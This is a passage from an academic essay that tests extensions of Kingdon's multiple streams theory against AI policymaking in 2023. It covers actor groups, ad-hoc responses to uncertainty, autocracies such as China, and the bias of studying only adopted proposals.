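Mukherjee and Howlett (2015), in *Who Is a Stream?*, treat several of these rivals as missing parts of Kingdon's theory. They object that Kingdon says too little about who acts. They argue that describing streams as flowing and interacting does not explain how anything happens, and that his category of the policy community groups together people with very different jobs.

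They therefore assign a group to each stream. Epistemic communities, networks of experts with recognised knowledge of a subject, define problems. Instrument constituencies develop solutions, and advocacy coalitions fight over which solution government adopts. On climate change, for example, scientists who describe the warming would belong to an epistemic community, supporters of emissions trading to an instrument constituency, and parties and campaigners with different views of the state's proper role to advocacy coalitions. Having different people work in each stream also explains why the streams stay apart most of the time.

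AI fits this division poorly. CSET's researchers described China's dependence on foreign chips, recommended a tool that exploited it, and in some cases joined the government that adopted the tool. In 2023 company executives warned of extinction and proposed remedies within the same month. Mukherjee and Howlett accept that membership can overlap and say researchers have to find out how much in each case. The groups may not have separated yet because AI has few experts. If so, the division should become clearer as the field grows.

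Their proposal makes the theory more realistic but also harder to refute. If evidence for coalitions, constituencies and expert communities all counts as support for an expanded multiple streams theory, the rival theories no longer predict anything different. The comparison is more useful if each theory keeps its own predictions.

### Acting without a ready proposal

A recent extension challenges the readiness prediction. Hemesath and Georg Wenzelburger argue that Kingdon's idea of ambiguity mostly describes situations with too much information. Early in a crisis, officials may instead have too little, because nobody knows enough to describe the problem or judge a remedy.

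Their example is a coastal city where the sea suddenly rises. At first, nobody knows the cause, which neighbourhoods are at risk, or whether the water will go down again. Specialists cannot tell whether a sea wall is feasible because they don't know what it would have to withstand. Once they have collected some data, people start to argue about sea walls, building restrictions and the quality of the data. Kingdon's theory describes that later argument well, but the city may have had to act before it began.

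According to Hemesath and Wenzelburger, governments in such conditions adopt "ad-hoc solutions". These are temporary measures based on a rule of thumb, such as the precautionary principle (restrict something until there is evidence that it is safe), or borrowed from another field. Hemesath and Wenzelburger cite the European moratorium on genetically modified crops and early rules on nanotechnology. Because nobody can assess technical feasibility, officials give more weight to whether a measure seems morally right and whether the public will support it. They also rely more on experts with strong reputations, who can open a policy window by making people worry about the uncertainty itself.

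The argument fits parts of 2023. Geoffrey Hinton was a credible expert warning about a danger that nobody could measure, and many officials listened. But Hemesath and Wenzelburger consider precautionary rules a particularly likely result, and neither the US nor the UK government adopted any for frontier models that year. Both rejected the proposed pause and mostly chose reports, tests and voluntary agreements. Officials may adopt precautionary rules only when they fear a technology more than they want its benefits, and with AI they rarely did. Choosing to collect information could itself be a response to uncertainty, but if the theory fits both a ban and a request for reports, it does little to predict which one officials will choose.

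The authors describe their revised hypotheses as mainly theoretical and in need of testing. They suggest measuring uncertainty by how much experts disagree, how little data exists and how new the subject is. For AI, a researcher could compare early rules with later ones. If the extension is right, early rules should draw more on analogies with other fields and less on detailed earlier proposals than later ones do. The extension also predicts that better evidence will sharpen disagreement, because each side will have more facts to interpret in its own way.

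### Does the theory work outside democracies?

The theory also changes when researchers apply it to countries without competitive elections. Herweg and colleagues derived fifteen hypotheses for autocracies, several of which alter the conditions for adoption. A proposal that the leader is unlikely to approve has little chance of adoption, and experts have less reason to keep it ready for the next government. A proposal that matters greatly to the leader may go ahead even if it is unaffordable or technically doubtful. A problem window is more likely to open when a condition threatens the regime's stability or the people whose support the leader needs. The leader may even choose a solution before the person who developed it starts to advocate it.

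China's 2023 measures on generative AI are consistent with much of this, since their strictest duties apply to services that could sway public opinion. They also fit the readiness prediction. China had already required companies to register some recommendation algorithms from March 2022, so officials could apply that procedure to chatbots within months. But China is only one country, and it is a fairly easy test because it has a capable bureaucracy and a long history of controlling the internet.

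The adaptation would be less convincing if it added a new hypothesis for every mismatch. Herweg and colleagues partly avoid this by stating conditions that could turn out to be false. For example, researchers could test whether censorship limits who can be a problem broker by comparing AI rules across several autocracies whose media are more or less restricted. Official Chinese accounts alone would not be enough for this test, because they are unlikely to record who first raised a problem in private.

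### Counting the proposals that failed

The most serious problem, for the rival theories as much as for Kingdon's, is that researchers usually start from adopted policies and rarely count ready proposals that failed, because failures leave fewer documents and attract less interest. The case studies of policy entrepreneurs have the same problem.

A made-up example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a researcher studies 20 adopted laws and finds that 18 of them had a ready proposal behind them. This looks like strong support for preparation. But suppose there were also 200 proposals that failed, and 180 of those had been ready too:

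| | Adopted | Failed | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready proposal | 18 | 180 | 9% |
| No ready proposal | 2 | 20 | 9% |

If 9 per cent of proposals succeeded whether or not they were ready, readiness made no difference. If only 60 of the failed proposals were ready, 23 per cent of ready proposals succeeded, compared with just over 1 per cent of the others. The 20 successes look the same in both cases, so the researcher cannot tell which is true by studying the successes alone, however closely.

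The same applies to entrepreneurs and windows. Matheny and his colleagues had a good proposal and access to the White House, but other people with access also had good proposals that went nowhere. Brookings asks why some policies reach the agenda but are never adopted, which at least draws attention to the missing cases. Muehlhauser's list from April 2023 also helps, but twelve ideas from one group are too few to test the theory.

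AI bills offer a better sample, since legislatures record the ones that fail. A researcher could take every AI bill introduced in Congress and the larger states from 2023 onwards and have two people rate its readiness, its sponsors' connections and the political conditions at the time. The raters would use only documents written before the first vote, without knowing the bill's outcome. The sample would still miss ideas that specialists abandoned before anyone drafted a bill, and most ideas may fall into that group. Hiding the outcome of a famous bill such as S.B. 1047 from the raters would also be difficult, so less famous bills would probably provide more reliable evidence.
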